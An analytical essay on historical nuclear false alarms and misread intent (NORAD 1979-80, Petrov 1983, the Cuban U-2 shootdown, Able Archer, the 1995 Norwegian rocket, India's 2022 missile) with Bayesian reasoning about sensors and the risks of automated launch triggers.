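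On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon tracked a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes his later recollection that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In a memo released by the White House (1979), Odom added that he could have connected the president at once, but only to "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made". He received alerts at the lowest warning level two or three times a year.

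Faulty equipment also caused false warnings. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications fault might transmit false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. Other alarms begin when someone mistakes a real launch for an attack, as when a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

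On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that the display included more than 200 missiles launched from submarines (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). A later National Security Archive post gives a total of 1,400 missiles.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation passed into the live warning display. Investigators never found out how. After four months of tests, NORAD commander General James Hartinger (1980) reported that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether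 a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The simulated attack was realistic enough that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell it was false. But the satellites and radars also sent some of their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed an inconsistency within a minute, because the sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown's report, a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

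Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to higher alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs after receiving the warning, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he also had access to the military's records and wrote within two weeks of the event. Crews may have heard the warning without any formal change in their alert level.

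The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter five days later that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for running tests but was refused the money. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a separate test facility.

Brown had meanwhile assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Yet test data entered the system as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, software at a new radar site mistook a simulated missile for a real one. On the second, someone set a switch to the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia. A general was monitoring both tests, and everyone receiving data from the second had been told 72 hours in advance. These precautions made the test data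 easier to recognise, and neither error caused a military reaction.

### June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared the messages began to fail, and some of the zeros became 2s at random.

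On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The fault returned early on 3 June. SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count quickly rose to 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack because its own screens received their data by another route. But in less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

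The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen began to show 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by radar. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had apparently all landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

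Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

A famous story told by Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, may belong to this night. Gates wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The numbers fit June better, since 200 submarine missiles and a further 2,020 make 2,220, close to the 2,200 in Odom's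 second call.

After the alarm, NORAD installed software to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault returned, the new software failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. In July Brown told Carter that engineers had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They were less sure how the same officers would have coped if a real attack had begun with stray and erroneous data. Brown remained confident that the safeguards would prevent anything irreversible, but told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford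 University, has criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip instead of the design of the command system. He argued that the outcome might have been worse if the false warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

There is less evidence for the best-known Soviet alarm. Podvig notes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are almost non-existent, so most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

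Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Tension was already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

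Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls the alarm the "autumn equinox incident" because the sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

Petrov reported that the alarm was false. RFE/RL gives his reasons: a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

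Petrov had good reason to distrust the warning system. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. His other reasons for doubting the alarm were weaker. The American war plan had included limited strikes since 1976, so an attack with five missiles was unlikely but not impossible. The lack of radar confirmation also proved little in the first few minutes, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to detect the missiles soon after launch.

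IEEE Spectrum's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) explains that the alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, therefore could not have kept it from his superiors. He could only tell them that he thought it was false. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), a post on Podvig's website, also objects that the popular version assumes the Soviet Union would launch on a warning alone. The usual Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions. None of these accounts mentions any movement by Soviet missiles or bombers.

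### What an automatic system would have done

An automated system's response to the June 1980 false alarm would have depended on where it got its data. A system connected only to NORAD's messages would have received reports of thousands of missiles over the same line that carried real warnings. Several algorithms reading that line could all have treated the reports as real, so requiring them to agree unanimously, as Lowther and McGiffin's design does, would not necessarily have helped.

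A machine that also read the satellites and radars directly, and acted only if they confirmed an attack, would have rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Even a simple check on the order of events could have exposed some of the June data as false, since missiles cannot land before any sensor has detected them.

The Soviet alarm would have been harder for a machine to reject because the false data came from the satellite itself. A machine that relied on satellites alone might have treated the five reported launches as an attack, while one that also required radar confirmation would not have received it, because there were no missiles to detect.

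The closest thing to an automatic response in these cases is SAC's rule for its bombers. Duty officers had orders to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack, and they did so on 3 and 6 June, even though NORAD had no sign of an attack. Brown (1980) explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that bombers on the ground needed every available minute to escape, so the alert had to begin however unlikely the warning seemed. The rule was sensible for starting engines because crews could switch them off again, but a missile launch tied to the same trigger would have started a war. According to Budura, SAC agreed after June to wait until NORAD had at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data confirmed it.

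Nobody can know whether engineers building an automatic system in the 1970s would have included the checks that seem obvious now. Before June 1980, for example, NORAD's staff had no display of the messages they were sending to other command posts. It is also unclear whether the automatic mode would have been on during either American alarm. Lowther and McGiffin expect a president to switch it on in a crisis, and neither alarm came during an acute one.

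Officers correctly dismissed all 147 possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, which is encouraging but limited evidence of human reliability. Even with a one in 100 chance of wrongly confirming each threat, they would have had about a 23 percent chance of dismissing all 147 correctly. Most of those cases were also probably much easier to judge than the alarms of November and June.

### Why most alarms are false

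The officers in 1979 and 1980 had a reason for doubt before they looked at any screen, which is that nuclear attacks are extremely rare. Bayes' rule combines that rarity with the quality of the sensor:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The left side is the probability that an attack is under way, given that the alarm has sounded. On the right, *p* is the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and *f* is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

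The following figures are invented. Suppose the chance that an attack begins in any given hour is one in a million, or about once in 114 years. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks. In any hour without an attack, it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or slightly less than one false alarm a year.

In 100 million hours, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 10,099 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real. The share is this low, even though the sensor is very accurate, because the hours without an attack vastly outnumber the hours with one.

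People who hear a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to dismiss a real one.

### What a second sensor adds

Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology, or confirmation by two types of sensor, a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system. Suppose a second sensor is as good as the first and independent of it. In 100 million hours, both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Both would raise a false alarm in the same hour only about once, because the chance of that in any hour is one in 10,000 multiplied by one in 10,000, or one in 100 million. An alarm from both sensors would therefore be correct about 99 percent of the time.

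That result depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose each hour also carries a one in 100,000 chance of a fault that makes both sensors appear to report an attack. This fault is a tenth as likely as a false alarm from a given sensor, but it would still produce about 1,000 false double alarms in 100 million hours. The chance that a double alarm is real would then fall from about 99 percent to about 9 percent.

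The failures at NORAD were shared faults of this kind. The satellites and radars were independent, but their data passed through NORAD's computers, where a fault could produce false warnings that seemed to come from both. The other command posts had a separate check through direct links to the satellites and some radars, but SAC received data from the northern radars that watched for intercontinental missiles only through NORAD. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by those radars, its officers had no direct radar display to check the number against.

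Dual phenomenology also requires both kinds of sensor to work. Headlines in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning* archive reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December that this part of the system was "not in good shape". A post the following month was slightly more hopeful. If the satellites failed, Russia would have to rely on radars alone, which detect missiles later, and no other type of sensor could check the radars' warnings.

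### Why a crisis makes an alarm more convincing

Now suppose a serious crisis raises the chance that an attack begins in a given hour from one in a million to one in 1,000, or about 2 percent a day. A single alarm that had about a 1 percent chance of being real in peacetime now has about a 91 percent chance, even though the sensor is no better and raises false alarms just as often.

| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack in peacetime | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
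|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack, with no second sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors report an attack | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a possible shared fault report an attack | 9% | 99% |
| One of two independent sensors reports an attack and the other does not | 0.01% | 9% |

If the prior is right, a leader who believes the crisis alarm is reasoning correctly. But nobody can measure the chance that an opponent will attack in the next hour. The 91 percent falls to about 50 percent if the true prior is one in 10,000, or if the crisis makes false alarms ten times as common, perhaps because the opponent is holding exercises or interfering with the sensors. If both happen, it falls to about 9 percent.

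A president would be most likely to turn on the automatic mode in such a crisis. The people who set the machine's rules would then find a single alarm unusually convincing, and nobody would check it before the machine acted. If the system relied on one sensor from the example throughout a 13-day crisis, it would have about a 3 percent chance of launching by mistake. Requiring alarms from two sensors would cut that chance to about 0.3 percent, nearly all of it from the possible shared fault.

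A machine might weigh such probabilities better than a frightened person if its designers gave it a sound prior. But a prior set in peacetime could be too low in a crisis, and one raised for a crisis would be based on the leaders' own fears.

### How sure a government should be before it acts

What a government should do depends on both the probability of an attack and the harm each possible mistake would cause: launching when there is no attack, or waiting when there is one. Let *P* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *F* be the loss from launching when there is no attack, including the war that would follow. Let *D* be the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. *D* excludes the damage the attack would do anyway, since launching at once would not stop missiles already in flight.

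A government that responds at once has an expected loss of (1 − *P*)*F*, while a government that waits has an expected loss of *PD*. Responding at once is better only if (1 − *P*)*F* is less than *PD*, which rearranges to:

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

If the two losses are equal, the government should respond when an attack is more likely than not. Suppose *F* is 100, in invented units. If the loss from waiting is 25, the threshold is 80 percent, and a single alarm in a crisis, which makes an attack 91 percent likely, would justify an immediate launch. If the loss from waiting is only 1, the threshold rises to about 99 percent, and the same alarm would not be enough.

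A secure second strike lowers *D*, because a government that waits loses mainly the missiles in its silos. If the loss from waiting is 0.1 in the same units, the threshold is about 99.9 percent. If waiting causes no loss, no alarm can justify launching at once.

Odom made a related argument in the autumn of 1979, when he questioned the recent addition of launch under attack to the American war plan. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, and that a quick American launch would hit "empty Soviet silos". If he was right about the targets, launching quickly gained little, so *D* was small.

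A government that fears decapitation will think *D* is large, because it might lose any chance to retaliate if it waits. Its threshold will be lower, so it will be more likely to act on a false alarm. Much of the disagreement over launch under attack is therefore about how much a country would lose by waiting, and better sensors cannot answer that question.

The president can also usually wait for more evidence before deciding whether to launch. In Blair's timeline, radars can check the satellite warning before the president has to choose. With the invented crisis figures, the probability that a satellite alarm is real rises from 91 percent to almost certain if an independent radar confirms it, and falls to 9 percent if the radar detects nothing. Waiting a few minutes can therefore be very useful. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, warned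 that launch on warning leaves so little time that the procedures have to be "almost automatic", with little or no chance to recognise a false alarm.

The formula applies to one alarm and does not show whether the threat of a fast launch would have deterred the attack. It also needs values for *F* and *D* that nobody can measure. A president can decide without writing them down, but the engineers of an automatic system have to choose a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

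### What machine learning could improve

Machine learning could probably reduce some kinds of false alarm. Sensors have recorded thousands of harmless events, including the 3,703 routine ones in Hart and Goldwater's count, as well as many missile tests and space launches. A program could learn from these records to tell a rocket's exhaust from sunlight on clouds. It could also compare data from all the sensors within seconds and flag that one command post was receiving numbers that no satellite or radar supported.

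But even a large improvement would not make a single peacetime alarm reliable. If a better program made false alarms 100 times rarer in the example above, so that *f* fell to one in a million, an alarm would still be correct only about half the time. Better programs for reading each sensor also would not help much with the shared fault. A double alarm would still have about a 9 percent chance of being correct, because the fault causes almost all false double alarms.

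A program trained on past launches also learns to recognise missiles, which is different from recognising an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading towards the United States. The missiles were real, so even perfect detection would not have shown whether they were part of an attack.

These systems are also hard to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system detects at least 99 percent of attacks, engineers would need to observe about 300 attacks without a miss, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack. False alarms are easier to test for because the system can run in peacetime. Showing that they occur less than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without one, or nearly three and a half years. Showing that a shared fault occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would take about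 34 years, and any major change to the software could mean restarting the test.

Engineers have to test detection systems with simulated attacks, and the test data become a hazard if they reach the live system, as they did in November 1979. The more realistic the data, the harder they are to recognise as false.

The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people usually do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. In June 1980, officers could explain why they rejected the alarm, and others could check their reasons against the sensors. A program that reported only "97 percent likely to be an attack" would leave nothing to check. It would be more useful if it also showed which sensors had detected the missiles, which had not, and whether the sensors' data had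 passed through the same computer.

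## Misread intent: real events given the wrong meaning

Misread intent starts with a real event, such as a missile launch or the shooting down of a plane, whereas a false alarm reports an attack that is not happening. The sensors report the event correctly, and the error is in judging who ordered it, why, or what will come next. Better sensors do not fix this kind of error, because they can measure a missile's speed and course more accurately but cannot detect what its owner intended.

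### The U-2 plan of October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Much of the evidence came from U-2s, American spy planes that flew about 20 kilometres up, within reach of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the island. On 23 October President Kennedy and his advisers discussed what to do if one of those missiles brought down a U-2. Kennedy taped the meeting, and Zelikow, May and colleagues edited the transcript, *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council*.

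Defense Secretary McNamara expected to hear of the loss of a U-2 within about 15 minutes. He proposed keeping aircraft ready so that about eight could destroy the missile site within two hours of the shootdown. The government could then announce the loss and the response almost together. Kennedy agreed, and suggested warning at the same time that the United States would destroy every such site if it lost another U-2. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it highly unlikely that they could identify the site that had fired, but said this did not really matter.

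Kennedy approved a "contingency plan", not a standing order to strike, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). Officials would tell him of the incident and, if it was clearly a hostile act, he could expect them to recommend "immediate retaliation" against the most likely site. McNamara could decide in his place only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of "hostile Cuban action" was very clear. The plan was a predetermined response option in manual mode, because the advisers had settled the trigger, target, aircraft and timing in advance but left the decision to a person.

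The second condition was already slightly inaccurate in the minutes. On the tape, Kennedy spoke only of "action against us", but the minutes limited this to Cuban action, although the Americans came to believe that Soviet crews operated the missiles.

### Who ordered the shootdown

Four days later a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In *Dragon Lady Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the decision from Soviet officers' accounts. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had told his troops that morning to fire only if attacked directly. Anderson then spent more than an hour over the island photographing Soviet positions, while regimental commanders pressed for permission to fire. Pliev was ill and had gone to rest, and two of his deputies, Generals Grechko and Garbuz, could not reach him. They knew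 he had forbidden anyone to fire at American planes without his order, but Grechko decided to shoot anyway, telling Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it."

The Soviet documents fit this account. In *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962) reported at 10:45 the next morning, more than 16 hours after the shootdown, that the aim had been to keep the photographs out of American hands. That afternoon, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliev he had been "too hasty", at a time when a peaceful agreement was emerging. In a second telegram that evening, Malinovsky (1962) referred to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles and told Pliev to keep his fighters on the ground as well.

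### How Kennedy's advisers read it

Nearly everyone in Washington assumed that Moscow had ordered the shootdown. Kennedy had received a conciliatory private letter from Khrushchev the night before and a tougher public one that morning. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, published in *International Security*, show him trying to fit the shootdown into this sequence. He called it "much of an escalation by them" and asked how to explain the "change of orders". CIA director John McCone also spoke of a new order. Another adviser reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on its own, but that a Russian crew launching an anti-aircraft missile "is not any accident". Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, concluded that the Soviets had "upped the price, and they've upped the action".

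The adviser was right that the crew had fired on purpose, but Khrushchev had not intended them to fire. Vice President Lyndon Johnson came closest to the truth when he worried aloud that "some crazy Russian captain" might pull a trigger.

McNamara and Taylor both wanted to destroy the site the next morning. When Bundy asked whether they could do it that night, McNamara said it was too late. The shootdown had happened in the late morning, Washington time, but the Joint Chiefs did not hear that the plane was overdue until 14:03. The delay was nearly three hours, rather than McNamara's 15 minutes, and confirmation took longer still.

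Kennedy did not order the strike. He doubted that removing one site would protect the next plane, and he saw no benefit in starting to "sort of half do it". He preferred to "keep tomorrow clean" and wait for a reply from Khrushchev, who was also in contact with U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations. By that evening Kennedy had a new plan, recorded in the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). If the other side fired on American planes again the next day, the United States would wait for the result of U Thant's talks and then attack the anti-aircraft sites across Cuba. Kennedy had gained a day, but the response he was planning was now much larger. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, before Kennedy had to decide whether to carry it out.

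### Whether an old decision should bind

The military chiefs had their own argument that evening. The main record of it is the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, handwritten in 1976. Taylor asked whether they should destroy a missile site. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said no, because "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler of the Army agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire a missile in return. Taylor objected that they had all recommended retaliation on the 23rd, and that if it was wise then, it was wise now. According to a comment in the notes, he was misremembering the chiefs' earlier position.

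The best argument for a stored response is Taylor's objection that people who think a problem through calmly should not abandon their answer when they become frightened. Wheeler replied that the facts had changed. New photographs suggested that the Soviets might have nuclear weapons in Cuba, so a small strike had become more dangerous. LeMay and Wheeler thought the stored response no longer suited the situation, but they were not arguing for restraint in general, since the chiefs wanted a full air attack on Cuba by Monday the 29th.

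If the plan had been automated, a machine would probably have carried it out. An American plane was down, the evidence of hostile action was good, and McNamara could name the site whose radar had been operating. The retaliatory strike would have killed Soviet soldiers while Khrushchev was considering Kennedy's latest letter. McNamara already expected a full air attack on Cuba to end in invasion, the Soviet Union to respond by striking American missiles in Turkey, and NATO then to hit Soviet ships or bases, which he called "damned dangerous". A raid on one site might not have started that sequence, but nobody in the room could be sure.

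The Soviet side of the story reflects less well on human judgement. Pliev's rule was to fire only if attacked, but Soviet officers in Cuba overrode it on the same day that Kennedy set aside an aggressive rule in Washington. A machine that strictly followed Pliev's rule would not have shot down Anderson's plane.

The unused plan may still have had some effect. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military was demanding to return fire and that the government would have to do so (Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*). Plokhy believes Khrushchev feared the shootdown would lead to all-out war, and that this was a key reason he accepted President Kennedy's terms.

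On the same day, another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the flight was a navigational error, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Soviet leaders could have mistaken it for a last look at their defences before a nuclear attack, since American bombers and missiles were one step short of readiness for war.

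### Able Archer 83

During an exercise called Able Archer 83 in November 1983, NATO staff officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

It came in a tense autumn. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down the South Korean airliner mentioned earlier. Soviet radar operators were right that an aircraft had entered prohibited airspace, but their commanders mistook it for a spy plane. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found a record in the East German files of a senior KGB officer discussing the incident with the head of East Germany's secret police. The officer said the Soviets would not have fired had they known it was an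 airliner, but that "everything pointed in the other direction".

The exercise also had some new features. The National Security Archive lists untried methods of communicating nuclear orders and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Before it began, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

The evidence of real alarm is mostly American. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews secret intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015). The board thought some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed American air force intelligence in Europe at the time, later described an alert by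 the Soviet 4th Air Army. Intercepted signals indicated that it "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). Perroots decided not to respond with an American alert.

Miles, who worked from the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, rejects the idea that there was a near miss. Many accounts say the alarm was raised by RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect signs of a surprise nuclear attack, but Miles found that in 1983 it was still little more than a research project. He also quotes Yurii Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during the exercise, saying in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "is not willing to start a war". In his view, Western officials may have sincerely believed in the danger, and left many documents saying so, but still have been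 entirely wrong. War on the Rocks (2021) likewise argues that historians should use Eastern archives, not American intelligence reports, to establish what Warsaw Pact leaders believed.

The two bodies of evidence partly concern different people. Intercepts can show that an air army loaded weapons, but not what the Politburo thought, and a commander may take precautions against an attack he considers unlikely. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that some Soviet units went on alert, but weak that Soviet leaders considered striking first. The record was already incomplete, and the National Security Archive reports that the State Department removed documents on the scare from its published official history after a court ruling in 2024, the first known removal of this kind.

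An automatic system's response would depend less on the leaders' state of mind than on the signs it was built to count. If engineers had finished RYaN and connected its output to a trigger, it would have counted new message formats, aircraft carrying what looked like warheads and an airlift under radio silence as evidence of an attack. All of these signs were real. If Soviet leaders stayed calm, it was because they understood that NATO held exercises every autumn and had reasons not to start a war.

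### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a large rocket climbing from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American missile submarines might patrol. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

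The warning went up the chain of command, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was the closest any country has come to launching nuclear weapons by mistake, as some writers believe. Activating the briefcase connects a leader to advisers and does not mean that anyone has proposed a launch. The rocket was soon visibly heading away from Russia, and Russian satellites could watch the American missile fields, where nothing was happening. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to present himself as in command of his forces. His statement does not show that any officer recommended firing.

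*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the rocket, Able Archer and Petrov's alarm as case studies but sets aside the debate over which of them were truly close calls. It focuses instead on how people decide when they do not understand what they are seeing. The rocket is a useful case even if the danger was small, because Russia had the one fact that explained the launch, but it had not reached the people who needed it. A machine connected only to the radars would have lacked that fact too.

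### India's missile in Pakistan

The clearest recent case involved India and Pakistan, two nuclear powers with a shared border and very short missile flight times. On 9 March 2022 a supersonic Indian cruise missile, widely identified as a BrahMos, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military said its radar operators had followed the missile from launch, and that it had spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace.

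India gave no public explanation for two days. Its defence ministry then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan thought this explanation too simple and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures.

About a week after the missile landed, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an early assessment suggested something was wrong. If that is accurate, Pakistani officers had a matching response ready and chose not to use it. They could see that a single missile with no military target near its path made little sense as an attack. The two countries were also not in a crisis. During a week of border fighting, the same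 missile would have looked much more like a deliberate strike.

India and Pakistan have agreed since 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Nobody can give advance notice of an accident, but India could have called Pakistan within minutes of it, and Pakistan complained that it had not.

### A conventional strike on a shared radar

In a conventional war, a country could misread a deliberate attack if its nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, meaning that they share sensors, communication links, bases or types of missile. An attack on one then looks like an attack on the other. *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) describes a growing consensus that nuclear war would most likely start from a regional conventional war, where entanglement matters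 most.

Here is an invented sequence in which every sensor works properly:

1. Country A and Country B are fighting over an island with conventional weapons. Both have nuclear weapons, and neither wants to use them.
2. B has a long-range radar on its coast. It watches for nuclear missiles and also directs B's air defences against A's bombers.
3. A's planners want a safe route for the bombers, so they destroy the radar with two conventional cruise missiles.
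4. B can no longer see part of the sky, and A's nuclear missiles would come from exactly that direction.
5. Years earlier, B's leaders had approved a trigger: if an enemy attacks the nuclear warning system and opens a gap in its coverage, B will fire a few nuclear weapons at the enemy's airfields. They reasoned that nobody would blind the system except to prepare a nuclear attack.
6. The condition is now true. In manual mode an officer presents the option to B's leader, and in automatic mode the missiles leave.

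A was trying to help its bombers, and B's trigger treats the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

B's reasoning fails because it overlooks A's other reasons for attacking the radar. Suppose B's leaders think there is a 1 percent chance that A is planning a nuclear first strike, and that if it were, it would attack the radar 90 percent of the time. If the radar only watched for nuclear missiles, A would have little other reason to attack it, and might do so only 1 percent of the time when not planning a first strike. By Bayes' rule, an attack would then raise the chance of a first strike from 1 percent to about 48 percent. But if the radar also directs air defences, A might attack it 30 percent of the time in an ordinary conventional war, and an attack would raise the chance of a first strike to only about 3 percent.

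So B should find an attack on a shared radar less alarming than an attack on a purely nuclear one. A trigger that B's planners wrote before the radar had a second role would still respond to both attacks in the same way. Losing the radar also makes waiting riskier, because B might not see a real attack in time. Its leaders could therefore feel pressed to act on weaker evidence when they can no longer use the radar to check it.

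In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Under the Russian doctrine then in force, an attack on critical sites whose loss would undermine a nuclear response could justify nuclear use. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so the strike could hardly have been the prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear attack, but an automated trigger that registered only damage to the radar would not have taken this into account.

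Completely separating conventional and nuclear forces is probably impossible. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) quotes a former American general who wanted "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces", because nuclear missions need conventional support. The Pentagon's programme to connect its conventional command networks also includes links to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where appropriate. Human staff normally check a target list for sites that an enemy might associate with its nuclear forces. The association warns that planning software with poor training data could give too little weight to the risk of striking such sites, and that people might not notice the error if the weapons were also partly autonomous.

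### Missiles with either kind of warhead

Several countries have missiles, such as Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26, that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Satellites and radars can identify the type of missile and predict where it will land, but they cannot determine which kind of warhead it carries.

When a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, an automated trigger has to treat it as one or the other. If the designers count every incoming missile of this type as nuclear, a conventional strike will bring a nuclear reply. If they count it as conventional until it explodes, they accept that a nuclear weapon may land before the country responds. The second rule is much safer for a country that can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate. Russia has fired many missiles of these types at Ukraine, all with conventional warheads, which also supports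 the second rule. But that record could mislead a government if a missile did carry a nuclear warhead.

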